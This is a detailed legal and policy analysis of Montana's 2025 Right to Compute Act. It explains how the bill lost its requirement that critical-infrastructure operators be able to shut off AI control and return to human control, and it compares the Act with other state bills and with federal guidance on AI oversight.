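# Montana SB 212 on AI in critical infrastructure: risk management and the dropped shutdown requirement

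## How the bill lost its shutdown requirement

Montana's Right to Compute Act is a 2025 state law that limits how far government may restrict people's ownership and use of computers, software and other computing tools. Its one requirement for users of artificial intelligence is that anyone who runs critical infrastructure, such as a power plant or a dam, with a "critical" AI system must write a risk management policy. The bill originally included a shutdown requirement, under which operators would have had to be able to take control from the AI and return it to people. A Senate committee deleted this requirement seven weeks before the governor signed the bill, but some published accounts still describe it as part of the law.

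The Act began as Senate Bill 212 and took effect when it was signed on 16 April 2025. It is chapter 150 of Montana's 2025 laws and sections 2-10-201 to 2-10-207 of the Montana Code.

### What the Act protects

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) rests on the state constitution's clauses on property and free expression. The legislature found that these clauses also contain a fundamental right to own and use technological tools. The act's term "computational resources" covers hardware, software, algorithms, sensors, networks, cryptography and machine learning, whether digital or analog. When the state, a county, a city or any other public body in Montana restricts the lawful private use of these resources, the restriction must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

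This test, which lawyers call strict scrutiny, is the most demanding one that US courts apply to government restrictions. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) explains that it puts the burden of proof on the government and is very hard to satisfy. Courts generally reserve it for rights such as freedom of speech. They review most laws far less strictly and tend to presume that the legislature studied the issue adequately. Appleseed AI's *The Right to Compute* contrasts this presumption with Montana's new standard.

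Under ordinary review, a county would need little more than a sensible reason to limit the hours when a data center may run noisy cooling equipment. The Act would require it to show that the limit serves an interest "of the highest order" and that no less restrictive rule would work. The Act makes the first part easier to show by listing some interests that qualify. Three of these are abating nuisances from data centers, addressing fraud, and protecting people, especially minors, from harmful deepfakes. The remaining item concerns AI in critical infrastructure, and its wording changed when the bill lost its shutdown requirement.

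### Where the bill came from

Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican state senator from Billings, sponsored the bill. It came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Montana on whose board Zolnikov serves, according to Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*. The institute relies on donations from individuals, foundations and corporations and does not disclose its donors, according to InfluenceWatch's *Frontier Institute*.

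In 2023, Zolnikov sponsored the state's consumer data privacy law and a "right to mine" law that shielded Bitcoin miners from discriminatory rules. The 2025 bill broadened the idea of a right to mine into a right to compute. In a profile by Murphy (2025), Zolnikov described this as "basically the right to use technology" and grouped computers with tools, vehicles and the printing press. He told Pluribus News that there had been "a lot of very bad AI legislation" elsewhere and that he wanted Montana to take the opposite approach.

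He wanted Montana to have some AI rules. "Let's open the door and then start restricting in a narrow, detailed way," he said in an interview for the Daily Montanan's *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana*. A shutdown rule for power plants and dams fits that description reasonably well, and the bill included one when it was introduced. The preamble gave a reason for such a rule, noting that technology industry leaders themselves see a high risk to public health and safety in some uses of powerful computing. The Act still contains that clause but not the shutdown requirement.

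### Section 4 in three versions

The Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), as Zolnikov introduced it, set out three steps on infrastructure for the "deployer" to carry out. A deployer is the individual, company or other organization that uses an AI system, as distinct from the developer that builds it.

The deployer first had to ensure that it could disable the AI system's control over the facility and revert to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". The bill set no specific time limit. Next, a deployer carrying out a full shutdown had to consider, as appropriate, the disruption the shutdown might cause, which is a real concern for a water treatment works or part of the electricity grid. Finally, the deployer had to implement a risk management policy, review it every year and test it. The policy had to include a fallback mechanism and a plan for redundancy and mitigation,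 so that the facility could keep running under the operator's control without the AI. The first requirement depended on this last one for much of its value, because an operator with nobody able to run the plant by hand will be slow to switch off the AI.

Zolnikov himself requested the amendment that removed the three steps, according to the committee draft of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), which lists Jason Mohr as the drafter. The amendment instead requires only that the deployer develop a "reasonable" risk management policy after deploying the system, and that the policy "considers" recognized guidance. The draft names the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology and a standard from the International Organization for Standardization, and it accepts other recognized frameworks. A plan the deployer prepared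 under federal requirements also counts as compliance.

The committee's amendment weakened the duty on deployers by requiring them to "develop" a policy rather than "implement" one. It also applied that duty to fewer deployers. The introduced bill covered any AI system that controlled a facility in whole or in part. The amended bill covers only "critical" AI, meaning systems that make, or are a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", with a long list of exclusions.

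The enrolled act, the final text sent to the governor, kept the committee's section 4. The same duty is now in section 2-10-205 of the Montana Code Annotated, *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025).

| Provision | Introduced bill | After the Senate committee | Enrolled act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability to disable the AI and revert to human control | Required | Deleted | Absent |
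| Fallback plan for running without the AI | Required | Deleted | Absent |
| Yearly review and testing of the policy | Required | Deleted | Absent |
| Risk management policy | Implement | Develop after deployment | Develop after deployment |
| AI that triggers the duty | Any AI system controlling the facility | "Critical" AI only | "Critical" AI only |
| Infrastructure item in the list of compelling interests | Facility "can be shut down" and returned to human control | Facility "develops a risk management policy" | Facility "develops a risk management policy" |
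| Compelling interest must be "in public health or safety" | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Fee" among the government actions that the Act restrains | Yes | Yes | No |

The list of compelling interests changed along with section 4. In the introduced bill, the legislature declared in advance that ensuring an AI-run facility "can be shut down" and returned to human control was a sufficient reason to restrict computing. The amendment replaced those words with an interest in ensuring that the facility "develops a risk management policy". Whether this change would hinder a later shutdown rule is disputed. The terms also don't fully match, since section 4 now refers to critical AI but the list still refers only to "an artificial intelligence system".

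The last two rows of the table record a separate, later change. The committee's version, printed as the second text of the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), still limited compelling interests to those "in public health or safety". The enrolled act drops that phrase, and its definition refers to protecting "the public" where the earlier texts had "the health and safety of the public". It also drops the word "fee". Both edits slightly loosen the Act's limits on government, since an interest no longer has to concern health or safety and the Act no longer names fees among the restrictions it covers.

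The most likely moment for that change is the Senate floor debate of 28 February, three days after the committee vote. The Daily Montanan's report of that debate quotes the strict scrutiny sentence and ends it at "compelling government interest", although the reporter may have cut the quotation short. The later history in LegiScan's *MT SB212* (2025) also supports this date, because the House concurred in the bill and it went straight to enrolling, whereas a House amendment would have needed another Senate vote. But LegiScan lists no Senate floor amendment, and PRIA's *Montana SB 212* (2025), another bill tracker, dates the third version of the text to 28 March, the day of the final House vote. The exact stage is therefore unconfirmed.

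### The votes, and the missing explanation

The legislature assigned a drafter to the bill in September 2024, and Zolnikov introduced it on 24 January 2025. On 30 January, the Senate Energy, Technology and Federal Relations Committee probably scheduled a hearing for 4 February. Trackers log the hearing itself on 30 January, but the entry for that day in FastDemocracy's *SB 212* (2025) gives a time and a room for 4 February.

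On 25 February the committee passed the amended bill 13–0. The full Senate approved it 50–0 on 28 February and again on third reading on 1 March, with all 18 Democrats in favor both times. In the House, the Business and Labor Committee backed it 20–0 on 21 March, with eight Democrats in favor. The full House was more divided, passing it 61–39 on second reading and 61–38 on third reading, on 28 March. On that final vote, Republicans voted 58–0 for the bill and Democrats voted 38–3 against it (Olness and Dietrich, 2025, *Senate Bill 212*). Governor Greg Gianforte, a Republican, signed it on 16 April.

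All of these votes came after Zolnikov had requested the amendment, and neither chamber voted on the bill with the shutdown requirement in it. The bill reached the House without the requirement, so the split vote there could not have been on whether to delete it. The roll calls also don't show why Democrats voted almost unanimously against the bill on the floor after Democrats had supported it in committee.

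No stated reason for the amendment has come to light, and the amendment itself contains none. *Montana Lawmakers Move to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (Sagner, 2025) quotes Zolnikov's committee remarks about innovation and the fear of the unknown, but none about shutdowns. Olness and Dietrich list no legal or fiscal note for the bill, so there is no official analysis of the requirement's cost or legality. Utilities may have objected, or Zolnikov may have decided that the rule did not fit a bill about restraining government, but there is no evidence for either explanation.

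### Why so many accounts still describe a shutdown mandate

The bill's official short title is partly to blame. When the committee rewrote section 4, it also changed "requiring shutdown capabilities" in the long title to "requiring a risk management policy". But the short title, which the state's bill listings use, still ends "requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure". That wording overstated even the introduced bill, which required the ability to shut out an AI system but never required anyone to do so. LegiScan, FastDemocracy and PRIA reproduce the short title. The Montana Department of Labor and Industry's slide deck *AI Legislative Update* puts it directly above an accurate quotation of the policy requirement.

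The way Montana prints amended bills may have added to the confusion. The committee's version shows deleted words in strikethrough beside the new ones. In a plain-text copy that loses the strikethrough, the old shutdown requirement appears to still be in the bill.

The mistake appeared in the press before the bill passed. On 24 March, Desroches (2025), in *Montana lawmakers consider regulations for artificial intelligence*, reported for Yellowstone Public Radio that the bill set up ways to return "a critical AI system" to human control in an emergency such as a cyberattack. An amendment had removed the human-control duty a month earlier. Oddly, the report used the word "critical", which that same amendment had added to the bill.

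After the signing, a press release spread the error. The Journal of Cyber Policy's *Montana Governor Signs Right to Compute Act into Law* (2025) reprinted the release, which was dated 21 April, promoted RightToCompute.ai, a campaign for similar laws, and listed a contact at Haltia AI, a startup supporting the campaign. According to the release, operators must review their risk management every year and have "a shutdown mechanism allowing reversion to human control within a reasonable time". The release presents the shutdown wording as a quotation, but it matches no version of the bill. It also quotes the strict scrutiny test with "in public health or safety" still included, which suggests that its writer was using an early draft.

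The local news site westernmt.news likewise reported, in *Montana Leads the Nation with Groundbreaking Right to Compute Act*, that the law includes "a shutdown mechanism and compulsory annual risk management reviews". This is weak corroboration, because the article probably drew on the release or on shared publicity material. It uses several of the same quotations as the release and gives the same wrong signing date, Thursday 17 April. The compliance vendor Captain Compliance later went further, writing on its blog that operators need "a kill switch".

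The week after the signing, MultiState compared the introduced bill with the enacted one and reported that the legislature had removed the requirement to be able to disable the AI and revert to human control, leaving only the risk management policy. The enrolled text confirms each point. Pluribus News also correctly described the provision as a requirement to have a policy.

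## What the law requires, and of whom

The infrastructure duty that the Senate committee kept is two sentences long. A deployer must write a risk management policy if the site is a critical infrastructure facility, an AI system controls at least part of it, and that system counts as "critical". No court is known to have interpreted any of these conditions, so operators and their lawyers have little guidance beyond the wording.

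### Which sites count

The Act takes its list of facilities from section 82-1-601 of the Montana Code, part of a 2021 law on trespass at industrial sites. The list in Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2023) has 22 categories. Many are energy sites, such as power plants, substations, transmission lines, refineries, wells and pipelines. Others include water and sewage treatment works, regulated dams, chemical factories, mines, telephone switching offices, wireless networks, rail yards, truck terminals, prisons and military installations. Construction sites for any of these facilities also count.

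In the same session that produced the Act, the Montana Legislature's *HB 257* (2025) extended the cable television category to broadband and other wired communications, so an internet provider's lines and equipment can now qualify. The number of categories stayed at 22.

Hospitals, data centers, banks and emergency call centers are not on the list, though a data center's own substation or power plant might count separately. The definition ends with a loosely worded clause that covers a fenced or posted oil, gas or chemical pipeline, tank, railroad facility "or other facility". Reading those last words to include any fenced building would leave the 22 categories with no purpose.

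Because the list comes from a trespass law, it has a condition that makes little sense for AI. A site in one of the 22 categories counts only if a fence or other barrier completely encloses it, or if signs forbid entry without authorization. Under a literal reading, the infrastructure duty doesn't cover a substation with neither, whatever software runs it. Most large plants have a fence, but spread-out assets such as power lines and railroad tracks are more likely to have gaps.

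The duty falls on whoever uses the AI, whether or not they own the site. If a utility hires a contractor to run its control software, both arguably use the system, and the Act has no rule for dividing the duty between them. A city that runs its own waterworks is probably a deployer too, since the definition includes any "other organization".

### What counts as control

The Act's definition of an AI system covers only systems that use machine learning, which leaves out a lot of conventional automation. For example, a relay that opens a circuit breaker whenever the current passes a fixed limit follows a rule that an engineer set, rather than one it learned from data.

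The Act does not define control "in whole or in part". The words "in part" seem to cover a system that runs only one pump or one spillway gate. It is less clear whether they cover a system that only gives advice. Such a system can be critical if it is a substantial factor in a person's decision, but the duty applies only if it also fully or partly controls the facility. Suppose a dispatcher sets a plant's output every hour after reading a model's forecast. The model influences each decision without operating any equipment. A court might find partial control if the dispatcher instead approved every recommendation without reading it, but the Act does not specify when advice becomes control.

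### What makes an AI system "critical"

Under Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025), an AI system is critical if its purpose, in both design and deployment, is to make a "consequential decision", or if it is a substantial factor in making one. It doesn't matter whether the deployer or an outside vendor designed it. The Act defines neither "consequential decision" nor "substantial factor". It does exempt a good deal:

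- systems intended to perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of work a person has already finished, prepare for an assessment relevant to a consequential decision, or detect decision-making patterns and departures from them
- a list of common technologies, including antivirus software, calculators, cybersecurity, databases, firewalls, networking, spam filters, spell-checkers, spreadsheets and search engines, plus "similar technologies"
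- technology that communicates in natural language to inform users, make recommendations, answer questions or generate other content, as long as an acceptable use policy prohibits unlawful content

The list includes spell-checkers, which aren't used to run infrastructure such as dams. This suggests that the wording came from another kind of bill. Very similar lists appear in the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) and the Virginia General Assembly's *House Bill No. 2094* (2025). Both were consumer-protection bills about algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful treatment of people on grounds such as race, age or disability when an organization uses AI.

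Virginia's bill is the closer match to Montana's. A version dated 27 January 2025, four weeks before Montana's committee amendment, has the same four exempt tasks and nearly the same list of technologies. Montana's drafter may not have copied it, since both could be based on an earlier text. Either way, Montana adopted the vocabulary of these bills without their definitions and with fewer of Colorado's limits.

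| Point | Montana SB 212 | Colorado SB 24-205 | Virginia HB 2094 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Consequential decision" | Undefined | Significantly affects a consumer's access to, or terms for, jobs, credit, housing and similar | Significantly affects a consumer's access to jobs, credit, housing, parole and similar |
| "Substantial factor" | Undefined | AI output that assists the decision and could change it | AI output that is the principal basis for the decision |
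| Listed technologies, such as firewalls | Exempt | Exempt unless they make a consequential decision or are a substantial factor in one | Exempt |
| Content that a chat system's use policy must prohibit | Unlawful | Discriminatory or harmful | Discriminatory or unlawful |
| When the deployer needs a risk policy | After deployment | Throughout the system's life cycle | Before use |
| Enforcer | None named | Attorney general | Attorney general |

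The exemption for listed technologies could matter at a water plant. An AI security tool might cut the plant's control network off from the outside world whenever it detects a possible attack, which could disrupt a whole town's water supply. Montana's law exempts the tool because it is cybersecurity technology.

Neither of the other two bills took effect. According to the bill tracker Plural, Virginia's governor vetoed HB 2094 on 24 March 2025 and the House sustained the veto on 2 April, two weeks before Montana's bill became law. Some supporters of regulation disliked the Virginia bill too. The privacy group EPIC wrote in *Virginia Governor Vetoes Weak AI Legislation* (2025) that residents would have gone unprotected because the bill was "so full of loopholes and exemptions". Montana's Act has most of the same exemptions.

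Colorado's 2024 AI law will never take effect because the governor signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, weeks before the original was due to start (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The replacement starts on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company x.AI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), does not require a risk management policy and relies on notices, records and human review. It still uses the term "consequential decision" for decisions about consumers, and it specifically excludes activities related to technology for "system reliability".

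### Decisions about people and decisions about equipment

The phrase "consequential decision" fits critical infrastructure systems badly. In the Colorado and Virginia bills, it means something like a bank refusing a loan or a landlord turning down a tenant. When a grid controller opens a breaker or a water plant's software adjusts the chlorine dose, thousands of people may feel the effects, but no one has applied for anything or been refused.

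On a narrow reading, the term Montana adopted keeps the meaning it already had in AI legislation, and the infrastructure duty reaches almost no control systems. The exemptions for spam filters and spell-checkers support this reading, since they belong to a law about consumer decisions. Prisons might be an exception, because they are on Montana's facility list and Virginia's definition included parole and release. AI that decided on releases could therefore qualify if it also controlled part of the prison.

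On a broad reading, the phrase has its everyday meaning of a decision with serious consequences, such as opening a spillway gate. MultiState seems to read it this way, since it describes the duty as limited to AI "making critical decisions" at vital facilities. The broad reading is better because Montana left out both the definition and the word "consumer" and put the phrase in a section about infrastructure. Courts also tend to avoid readings that leave a section with almost no effect. Even so, the broad reading is hard to apply, because the Act provides no way to tell a consequential change in pump speed from a routine one.

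An operator who is unsure can simply write the policy, which will usually cost much less than arguing over the phrase in court.

### What the policy has to contain

The duty in Montana Code Annotated to write a risk management policy begins "after deploying the system", so AI may be running part of a plant before the policy exists. Virginia's bill would have barred use until the policy was in place. Read literally, Montana's wording would not count a policy finished before deployment, though a court is unlikely to penalize an operator for finishing early.

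Montana requires the policy to be "reasonable" and to consider a recognized framework, but an operator can consider the framework's advice and then decline to follow it. Colorado's 2024 law was stricter. It required a policy that was "reasonable considering" the frameworks, which made them a standard for judging the policy. Colorado also required the policy to set out the principles, processes and staff for finding and reducing risk, while Montana does not specify what the policy must contain.

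Operators who choose the NIST AI Risk Management Framework will find four functions in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023):

- **Govern:** set policies, assign responsibility and train staff.
- **Map:** work out what the system is for, who depends on it and how it could cause harm.
- **Measure:** test for those harms before deployment and regularly afterwards.
- **Manage:** decide which risks to deal with first, act on them and plan for incidents.

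For a dam, this could mean naming the person responsible for the gate software, working out who is at risk downstream, testing the software on data from past floods, and deciding when staff should take over the gates. The functions break down into 72 numbered outcomes, and organizations may pick the ones that suit them.

One of these outcomes, Manage 2.4, is the closest thing to a shutdown provision that operators will find under the Act. It calls for mechanisms and clear responsibilities to "supersede, disengage, or deactivate AI systems" whose performance or results don't match their intended use. The companion guidance, NIST's *Manage*, suggests setting thresholds for bypassing or deactivating a system, planning for backup systems and regularly reviewing the bypass procedures. Another outcome, Measure 2.6, is that the AI "can fail safely", particularly when operating beyond the limits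 of its knowledge. Much of this resembles the fallback and redundancy plans that the committee deleted.

The Act makes none of this mandatory. An operator can choose a different framework, or read Manage 2.4 and decide not to follow it. The word "reasonable" may have more force, since a court could well reject a policy for AI-run dam gates that ignored how staff would take over. But the duty covers the policy document, so an operator could write a sensible policy on disengaging the AI and never install the means to do it.

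The Act refers to the "latest version" of the NIST framework, and NIST is revising version 1.0. If the revision weakened or dropped Manage 2.4, the guidance Montana operators consider would change without a vote by the legislature.

The other standard the Act names is "ISO/IEC 4200", almost certainly a typo for ISO/IEC 42001, which the Colorado and Virginia bills cite at the same point. ISO/IEC 42001 covers AI management systems, the standing procedures an organization uses to assess and treat risk. A NIST crosswalk matches its clauses to the outcomes in NIST's own framework. The typo should make little difference, because ISO/IEC 42001 would qualify anyway as another recognized framework.

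An operator who already has a plan under federal requirements is exempt from all of this, and the Act does not require the federal plan to mention AI.

### Who enforces it

The Act names no enforcer or penalty. It sets no deadline for writing the policy after deployment, and it does not require the operator to test, review or follow the policy, file it with an agency, or show it to anyone.

Other Montana law does little to fill the gap. The trespass law that supplies the facility list has serious penalties, but they apply to intruders. Under Montana Code Annotated's *Criminal penalties* (2025), someone who trespasses at a posted or fenced facility intending to damage it faces up to 18 months in prison. An operator does not break that law by lacking an AI policy. The Act is in a chapter on state agency actions affecting private property, which is unlikely to contain penalties for plant operators.

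No Montana statute appears to penalize an operator for failing to write the policy. The requirement might be enforced indirectly in two ways, both untested. A person injured when an AI system malfunctioned could sue for negligence and cite the missing policy as evidence of carelessness. A utility regulator might also use its general powers to ask for the policy.

The bill also had no fiscal note, so there is no sign that the legislature expected an agency to spend money on enforcement. Colorado's 2026 law, by comparison, puts the attorney general in charge of enforcement and gives the state's law department $46,190, assuming it will need two-fifths of a full-time employee.

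### Three cases

Applying the conditions to particular systems shows where the wording matters most. These results are interpretations of the text, and a court could disagree.

Suppose a utility lets a machine-learning model open and close breakers at a fenced substation. The list includes the site, and the model controls part of it. Cutting power to a neighborhood is a consequential decision in the everyday sense, so the broad reading requires the utility to write a policy, while the narrow reading does not. The utility could also argue that switching is a "narrow procedural task". That argument might work for software that carries out a person's switching order, but it is weak for a model that decides when to switch.

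A model that watches sensor data from a transformer and alerts staff to anomalies is probably outside the duty, because it doesn't operate anything. The exemption for preparatory tasks may also apply. The exemption for detecting deviations fits poorly, because it concerns deviations from a "decision-making pattern", whereas this model detects physical anomalies such as overheating. If the utility later lets the alarm disconnect the transformer automatically, the model will control equipment and the utility may need a policy.

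A language-model agent that reads plant data and advises operators would be a substantial factor in their decisions under Colorado's 2024 test if its advice could change the outcome. Under Virginia's test, it would be one only if the operators gave the advice no meaningful consideration. Montana has no test for a substantial factor, but that may not matter here, because advice alone is probably not control and the natural-language exemption covers technology that makes recommendations.

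If the operator lets the same agent send commands to pumps and valves, the agent clearly controls part of the plant, but it might still be exempt. The natural-language exemption extends to technology that "generates other content", and the operator could argue that a command is content. Colorado's 2024 law dealt with this problem by ending the exemption once the technology became a substantial factor in a consequential decision, but Montana's Act has no such limit. The better view is that the exemption describes systems meant to inform people, not agents that run pumps. Even so, an operator whose agent came with an ordinary acceptable use policy could plausibly argue that the Act requires no risk management policy for it.

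## How other states and the federal government treat the same risk

Bills in Ohio and South Carolina would create a duty much like Montana's, without a shutdown requirement. A California bill that died in August 2026 would have required people to approve an AI system's actions in advance, but only at state agencies. Federal cybersecurity agencies advise operators to keep a way of running without AI, but the advice is not binding. Binding federal rules for operators deal mostly with emergencies, accidents and cyberattacks.

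| Measure | Who must comply | What triggers the duty | Human override or shutdown | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montana SB 212 (law) | Any deployer | "Critical" AI that controls all or part of a listed facility | Not required | No one named | None |
| Ohio HB 392 (pending) | Anyone who implements or operates the AI | AI that controls all or part of a listed facility | Not required | No one named | None |
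| South Carolina H. 4657 (stalled) | Any deployer | "Critical" AI that controls nationally vital infrastructure | Not required | No one named | None |
| California SB 833 (died) | State agencies | AI used to run or oversee critical infrastructure | Approval before each action, or periodic review | The agency itself, which reports to the Department of Technology | None |
| CISA guidance (voluntary) | No one | AI in industrial control systems | Recommended | No one | None |
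| Grid reliability standards (binding) | Owners and operators of the high-voltage grid | Running the grid, with or without AI | Nothing specific to AI | Grid regulators | Fines |

### Right-to-compute bills in other states

The American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a group of mostly conservative state legislators and business members, drafts bills for states to copy. Its model *Right to Compute Act* leaves out the infrastructure duty in Montana's law. Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* calls the model and Montana's law nearly identical, but that is true only of their limits on government. The model mentions a risk management policy only in its list of compelling interests, so a government could justify a rule requiring one, but the model itself doesn't require operators to write one. It also doesn't define an AI system or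 a critical infrastructure facility.

New Hampshire came close to adopting this version. The New Hampshire General Court's *HB 1124* (2026) follows the model closely and adds a reference to the state's constitutional right to privacy. The bill has no infrastructure duty or shutdown clause. A House committee backed it 15–0, and the House passed it by voice vote on 11 March 2026. After a Senate vote on 14 May, it went to interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026).

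An earlier New Hampshire proposal, CACR 6, would have amended the state constitution to protect an individual's right to use "computation resources". The House rejected it on 7 January 2026, after a committee voted 17–0 to recommend against it, according to the New Hampshire General Court's docket for *CACR6* (2025).

Ohio's bill, the *Ohio Right to Compute Act* (HB 392), keeps the infrastructure duty and strengthens it. The bill covers any AI system that controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility. It doesn't use the term "consequential decision", so a utility whose model opens and closes breakers couldn't argue over the term's meaning. It exempts AI that can perform only procedural or preparatory tasks, AI that only carries out decisions people have already made, and tools used exclusively for cybersecurity. It doesn't exempt systems that communicate in natural language,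 so a language-model agent that chose when to start a waterworks' pumps would need a policy, whatever its terms of use.

Ohio operators would have to "implement" the policy before deployment or within a reasonable period afterwards. The policy would have to conform to applicable federal regulations and to a recognized AI risk framework, while Montana operators need only consider such a framework. This could indirectly impose part of the shutdown requirement that Montana dropped, since an operator who chose the NIST AI Risk Management Framework would find it hard to ignore its advice on deactivating a failing system. But the framework makes that advice optional, so the Ohio bill still would not require operators to have a way to shut a system down.

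HB 392 also leaves more room than SB 212 for a later shutdown rule. Its limit on government restrictions applies to state agencies and local governments but expressly excludes the legislature. The bill lists the "continued and reliable operation" of critical infrastructure as a compelling interest, which an agency could cite to justify a shutdown rule. For critical infrastructure, Montana's list includes only ensuring that a facility develops a policy.

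Ohio's bill, like Montana's law, names no enforcer and sets no penalty. Cape (2025), in the legislature's *Fiscal Note & Local Impact Statement*, expected state and local bodies that use AI to control critical infrastructure facilities to pay for writing and carrying out a policy. A House committee approved an amended version of the bill on 10 June 2026, the last action listed in FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute Act* (2025). The bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the two-year session ends in December 2026.

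The South Carolina General Assembly's *H. 4657* (2026) copies Montana's duty almost word for word. It has the same "critical" AI test and exemptions, lets operators write the policy after deployment, and repeats the mistaken reference to "ISO/IEC 4200", which also appears in Ohio's bill. The main change is the definition of critical infrastructure, which comes from federal law and covers physical or virtual systems vital to the whole United States. This removes Montana's odd condition about fences and warning signs, but it could leave out a small town's waterworks. The bill went to a House committee in January 2026, and the bill tracker LegiPlex showed no further action as of June.

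Some supporters of these bills have repeated the error about Montana's law. The Palmetto Promise Institute's *Montana Leads the Way on Digital Liberty. Will South Carolina Follow?* lists "override mechanisms that put humans back in control" among the law's key provisions. Neither the law nor H. 4657, which the institute backs, requires them. Barkley and Chinault's *Right to Compute Explained* states that such laws often combine risk policies with human oversight requirements, and that Montana's law "does exactly this". The article's later summary of the Montana law correctly mentions only the policy.

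Montana appears to be the only state to have enacted a right-to-compute law. Gizmodo reported that South Dakota was considering a similar bill and that Idaho's had failed in committee.

### California's human oversight bill

Unlike Montana's SB 212, California's SB 833 was meant to restrict AI. Senator Jerry McNerney introduced it in February 2025 as a statement of intent to prohibit AI from making or carrying out plans on critical infrastructure. CalMatters' *SB 833* preserves the successive versions of the bill, which became much less strict. By March it allowed AI to act if a person approved each action first.

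The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 833* (2026), covers only state agencies that operate, manage, oversee or control access to critical infrastructure, so a private power company would have had no duties under it. An agency using AI for such work would have had to make sure that a person monitored the system in real time and approved "any plan or action" before the system carried it out. If the agency's oversight staff decided that prior approval would be "substantially disruptive", the agency could have reviewed the AI's actions periodically instead.

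That exception could easily have become the normal practice for fast control systems. If a state agency used AI to adjust pumps every few seconds, waiting for approval each time would defeat the purpose of automating them. The agency would probably choose periodic review instead, and a person might then discover a bad adjustment only after it had taken effect.

Under the shutdown requirement in Montana's introduced bill, AI could have acted freely until someone decided to disable it, and the operator would have needed a tested plan for running the facility without it. SB 833's prior approval requirement would have involved people much earlier, but the bill didn't require a fallback plan or a means of disconnecting the system, so an agency could have complied without having staff able to run the equipment by hand.

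California's bill did more than Montana's law to make someone responsible. It would have required each agency to designate at least one trained employee for oversight, assess its AI systems every year and send a summary to the state's Department of Technology, but it set no penalty for failing to do so. A version from early July 2025 would have fined any public or private entity that failed to report serious AI incidents affecting critical infrastructure. The maximum fine was $500 for every seven days of delay, a trivial amount for a large utility. Lawmakers removed both the reporting duty and the fine on 17 July.

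The state Senate had "overwhelmingly approved" the bill by then, according to *Senate Approves McNerney’s Bill to Ensure Human Oversight of AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office. The Assembly Appropriations Committee, which reviews what bills would cost, held it on 13 August 2026, and the two-year session closed at the end of that month. A California Legislature analysis put the possible costs at hundreds of thousands to millions of dollars. In that analysis, the state fire agency reported that it already used human oversight for its AI tools but couldn't estimate the expense.

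### Laws for companies that build AI

Three states have passed laws that apply to large developers of the most powerful AI models: California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. All three center on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Since January 2026, for example, SB 53 has required developers of the largest models to publish safety protocols and report critical safety incidents to the state, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*.

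A utility doesn't become a large developer by buying access to one of these models and connecting it to a dam's gates. The company that built the model may have to report on the model's general risks but may know very little about the dam. Someone at the site still has to work out what happens to the gates if the model fails.

A draft federal bill from June 2026 would also require large developers to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. The bill would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models". Montana's infrastructure duty would probably survive such a ban, since it applies to organizations using AI and not to model development.

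### What federal agencies recommend

In November 2024 the Department of Homeland Security published a voluntary framework on AI in critical infrastructure. It divided responsibilities among cloud providers, AI developers, infrastructure operators, civil society and public bodies. A year later, the department's Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and partner agencies in the United States and abroad published more detailed advice for operators.

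CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) addresses AI in the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. Its advice covers nearly everything that Montana's Senate committee deleted. It recommends that operators have failsafes that return any AI-enabled process to manual control or traditional automation, and that they set performance thresholds below which the plant goes back to its non-AI systems. It also recommends that their incident plans explain how to bypass or replace the AI.

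The option of traditional automation matters because many industrial processes run too fast for a person to take over. A plant could switch from a machine-learning controller to a simpler one with fixed rules while staff work out what went wrong. The Montana bill as introduced referred only to reverting to "human control", which might have left operators unsure whether such a backup was enough.

CISA and its partners also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to run the plant during a failure, a problem an off switch can't solve. They recommend training staff to check the AI against other instruments and their own senses. They also advise operators to negotiate contracts that let them disable AI features built into a vendor's equipment. Without such a contract, a utility might have a shutdown policy that only the vendor can carry out.

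The agencies say language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. They also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. Montana's Act has no comparable limit.

None of this creates a legal duty. CISA states that the document imposes no requirements and that anyone who follows it does so voluntarily.

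NIST is working on its own guidance. Sheh and Stanley (2026), in *Concept Note*, proposed a version of NIST's AI framework, called a profile, for critical infrastructure, including industrial control systems. ANSI's *NIST to Develop of Profile for Trustworthy AI in Critical Infrastructure* (2026) lists AI systems that "degrade gracefully under adverse conditions while alerting human supervisors" among the profile's intended uses. Montana's Act refers to the latest version of the NIST framework itself, so operators may not have to consider a separate profile. A profile would still be much more useful to a dam operator than general advice for every kind of organization.

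### Which federal plans could satisfy Montana's law

The Montana Legislature did not specify which federal plans count as compliance with the infrastructure duty. A plan based on CISA's guidance, the federal document that best addresses the risk, doesn't count because the guidance is voluntary and the plan must be "prepared under federal requirements". A utility that followed all of CISA's recommendations would still have to meet Montana's ordinary test for a policy, though that should be easy.

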